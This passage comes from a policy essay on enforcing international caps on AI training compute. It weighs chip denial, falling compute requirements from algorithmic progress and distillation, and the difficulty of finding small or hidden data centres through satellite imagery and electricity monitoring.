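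The states most worried about AI will probably want the lowest cap, which is the hardest to enforce on outsiders by denying them chips. An outsider with only 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Those chips would fit in two ordinary servers, and they make up the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would let anyone in a member state keep unmonitored.

Supporters of a low cap can reply that an outsider could exceed it without building a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models of that size to be safe with current algorithms and wanted a buffer in case algorithms improved. If models became dangerous only at 10²⁷ FLOP, an outsider could exceed the cap tenfold and still be using only a hundredth of that amount. Members could then enforce a strict cap on one another through inspections and use chip denial to keep outsiders below a much higher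 level.

This is a good argument, and it makes denial look more useful than the first row of the table suggests. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is. Members' companies would also resent an outsider that trained models ten times larger than any they could train, even if those models were harmless.

Some proposals limit speed as well as total operations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one of the two proposals with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would also ban computing at more than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, roughly what 10,000 H100s can do. Denying chips is better suited to enforcing a speed limit than a limit on total operations, because the number of chips an outsider has directly determines how fast it can compute.

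### How fast the requirement falls

These figures assume today's methods, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite was estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training.

Some newer estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, ranging from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year by relating training compute to the length of tasks that models can complete, a method that also captures gains from later stages of training.

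Other estimates are much higher. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Aaron Scher (2025) asked how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached, which is the rate that matters most for an outsider trying to catch up. For each of several scores on a general index of AI ability, Scher measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. In one example, a new Qwen model outperformed one released seven and a half months earlier with only about a tenth of the training compute.

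Readers of Scher's post raised some reasonable objections. The results ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on the tests. Comparing training runs also leaves out the extra computing power that newer models often use to answer each question. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold. One critic still predicted that the training compute needed for a particular score would fall about 13-fold in the following year.

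Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a similar method and got estimates from twofold to 400-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay reviewing these studies, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. The case that the true figure is above threefold is fairly strong, but nobody can say how far above.

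The table shows how much the rate matters. A 1.5-fold gain is what Parshall assumes under a treaty that restricts research.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed in four years for what takes 10²⁴ today | FLOP needed in four years for what takes 10²⁷ today | H100s that could perform the larger run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 120,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 23,000 |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |
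| Tenfold | 10²⁰ | 10²³ | 12 |

A high cap is therefore easier to enforce than a low one, but only for a time. If efficiency triples each year, an outsider that needs 120,000 chips today would need 1,400 in four years, fewer than smugglers are believed to have sent to China in the Hao Global case alone. Members could lower the cap as efficiency improves, but that would make it harder to enforce on outsiders.

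The bottom row is probably too extreme. Epoch AI's essay points out that if efficiency grew tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that. Better training data may account for much of the difference.

### Whether isolation would slow an outsider down

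All the measured rates come from years when researchers published freely and had more chips every year. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict research in member states, and an outsider short of chips would struggle to test new ideas. The 1.5-fold rate, which Parshall takes from the researcher Robi Rahman, is an assumption, since nobody has observed AI research under such restrictions.

The best evidence that progress would slow comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

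Developers have made their largest runs about four times bigger each year, so some of the measured gain in efficiency may come from scale. An outsider that could not enlarge its runs would not get that part of the gain. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

Developers also need chips to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. An outsider without a large cluster could not easily tell which improvements would fail at large scale.

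Better data may explain much of the recent progress. Epoch AI's essay notes that models improved over the preceding year although training runs hardly grew. An outsider could hire people to write and check training examples, or generate them with existing models, and either would take far fewer chips than a frontier training run. It could also use every method researchers published before the treaty.

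Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of gains at the usual rate. They worry that members might get little warning of such inventions. A research ban makes them less likely in member states but can't rule them out elsewhere.

An outsider with a thousandth of the computing power it needs today would close the gap in about 17 years at a 1.5-fold yearly gain, six years at threefold and three years at tenfold. MIRI expects this to take many years, which would be right only if isolation slowed research considerably. That seems plausible for a small country with few AI researchers, but it is much less plausible for China, which has many and makes its own chips.

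### Copying a stronger model

An outsider can also save computing power by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's essay gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took about 3% as much computing power to train. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a copy would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or five weeks on 1,000 H100s. The ratio might not hold, because DistilBERT was a tiny model by today's standards and did far simpler tasks.

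Distillation reduces the computing power needed to reproduce an existing capability, but by itself it doesn't produce a greater one. If the world's best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, an outsider could approach its abilities with much less, but would need another method to surpass them. A cap that members obeyed would therefore also limit what outsiders could copy, because members would stop producing stronger models.

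This could change if one outsider had enough chips to train a better model than any member's. Other outsiders could then copy that model, even if they had few chips of their own. Denying chips to the best-equipped outsider would protect members from the others as well.

Distillation also affects how to read the estimates of falling compute needs. Scher deliberately included distilled models, because outsiders will use whatever methods work. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them from their main estimate, though developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. If distillation explains much of the rapid catch-up, outsiders may soon match today's models with little compute, then progress more slowly when they try to surpass them. One reader of Scher's post made this point and concluded that the implications for governance would be less dire.

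An outsider can still train a copy further, or start from any model that is free to download. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They accept that members can't stop people from using these models, but their draft would forbid anyone to train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. An outsider with 100 H100s could pass that limit in 12 days.

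Aguirre would count the computing power used to train the stronger model toward the copy's total. A copy of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would then count as more than 10²⁶ FLOP, however little computing power the copying took. This closes a loophole for developers in member states, provided that inspectors can tell where the training data came from, but it does nothing to stop an outsider.

### Small sites and missing chips

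If denial can't keep every outsider short of chips, members need to know how many chips each outsider has and where they are. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch AI's count, think further work could trace many of these chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

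Part of a remainder like this can be an accounting error. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) removed around a million H100-equivalents from its category for other owners, because it had failed to subtract some chips belonging to the American company Oracle. An owner may also be unknown without hiding anything, since many small companies don't publish what they buy. But if even one in a thousand of the missing million chips were in a secret data centre, those 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

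Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal where they are. Epoch AI had located data centres housing only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. Large sites stand out in satellite images mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site that draws 10 megawatts usually has rows of cooling towers or big water chillers, which look odd beside a small building. A one-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

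Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. They equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Parshall allows more power for cooling, which would bring the number closer to 6,000, and Belfield's figure of 27 megawatts for Llama 3's 16,000 chips implies about the same number. A site with 6,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days but would need more than five years to reach 10²⁷.

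An outsider could get round this by spreading the work over several sites. Ten sites with 6,000 chips each could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over six months, and satellites might miss all of them. Parshall's simulations suggest that splitting a run wastes little computing power unless there are very many sites, or they are short of memory or poorly connected. But nobody has shown publicly that it works for the largest models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a judgement that it remains "unclear" whether such training can keep up with the frontier. It also warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

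Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried could possibly hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. With that many, it could reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

Electricity use can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall examined whether American power companies could find clusters of 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, the same as 20 households. Unlike most businesses, such a cluster would use nearly the same amount day and night. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro used similar methods to look for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, many at sites of roughly this size, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

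A developer could hide its chips' power use behind the meter of a large factory or office building. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each conceal one 16-chip cluster. A developer would need around 130 such clusters to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. Inspectors would need to make fewer than 3,000 random visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they never missed a cluster at a site they visited. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. Low caps are therefore harder to enforce inside member states as well.

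Parshall's method assumes that inspectors can trust the meter readings and enter the buildings. A government outside the treaty could falsify the readings, refuse entry, or run the cluster on its own generators. Members would have to rely on satellites, informants, intercepted communications and records of who bought the chips. These might reveal a secret project but not how many chips it had, so members could not work out how soon it would finish a forbidden run.
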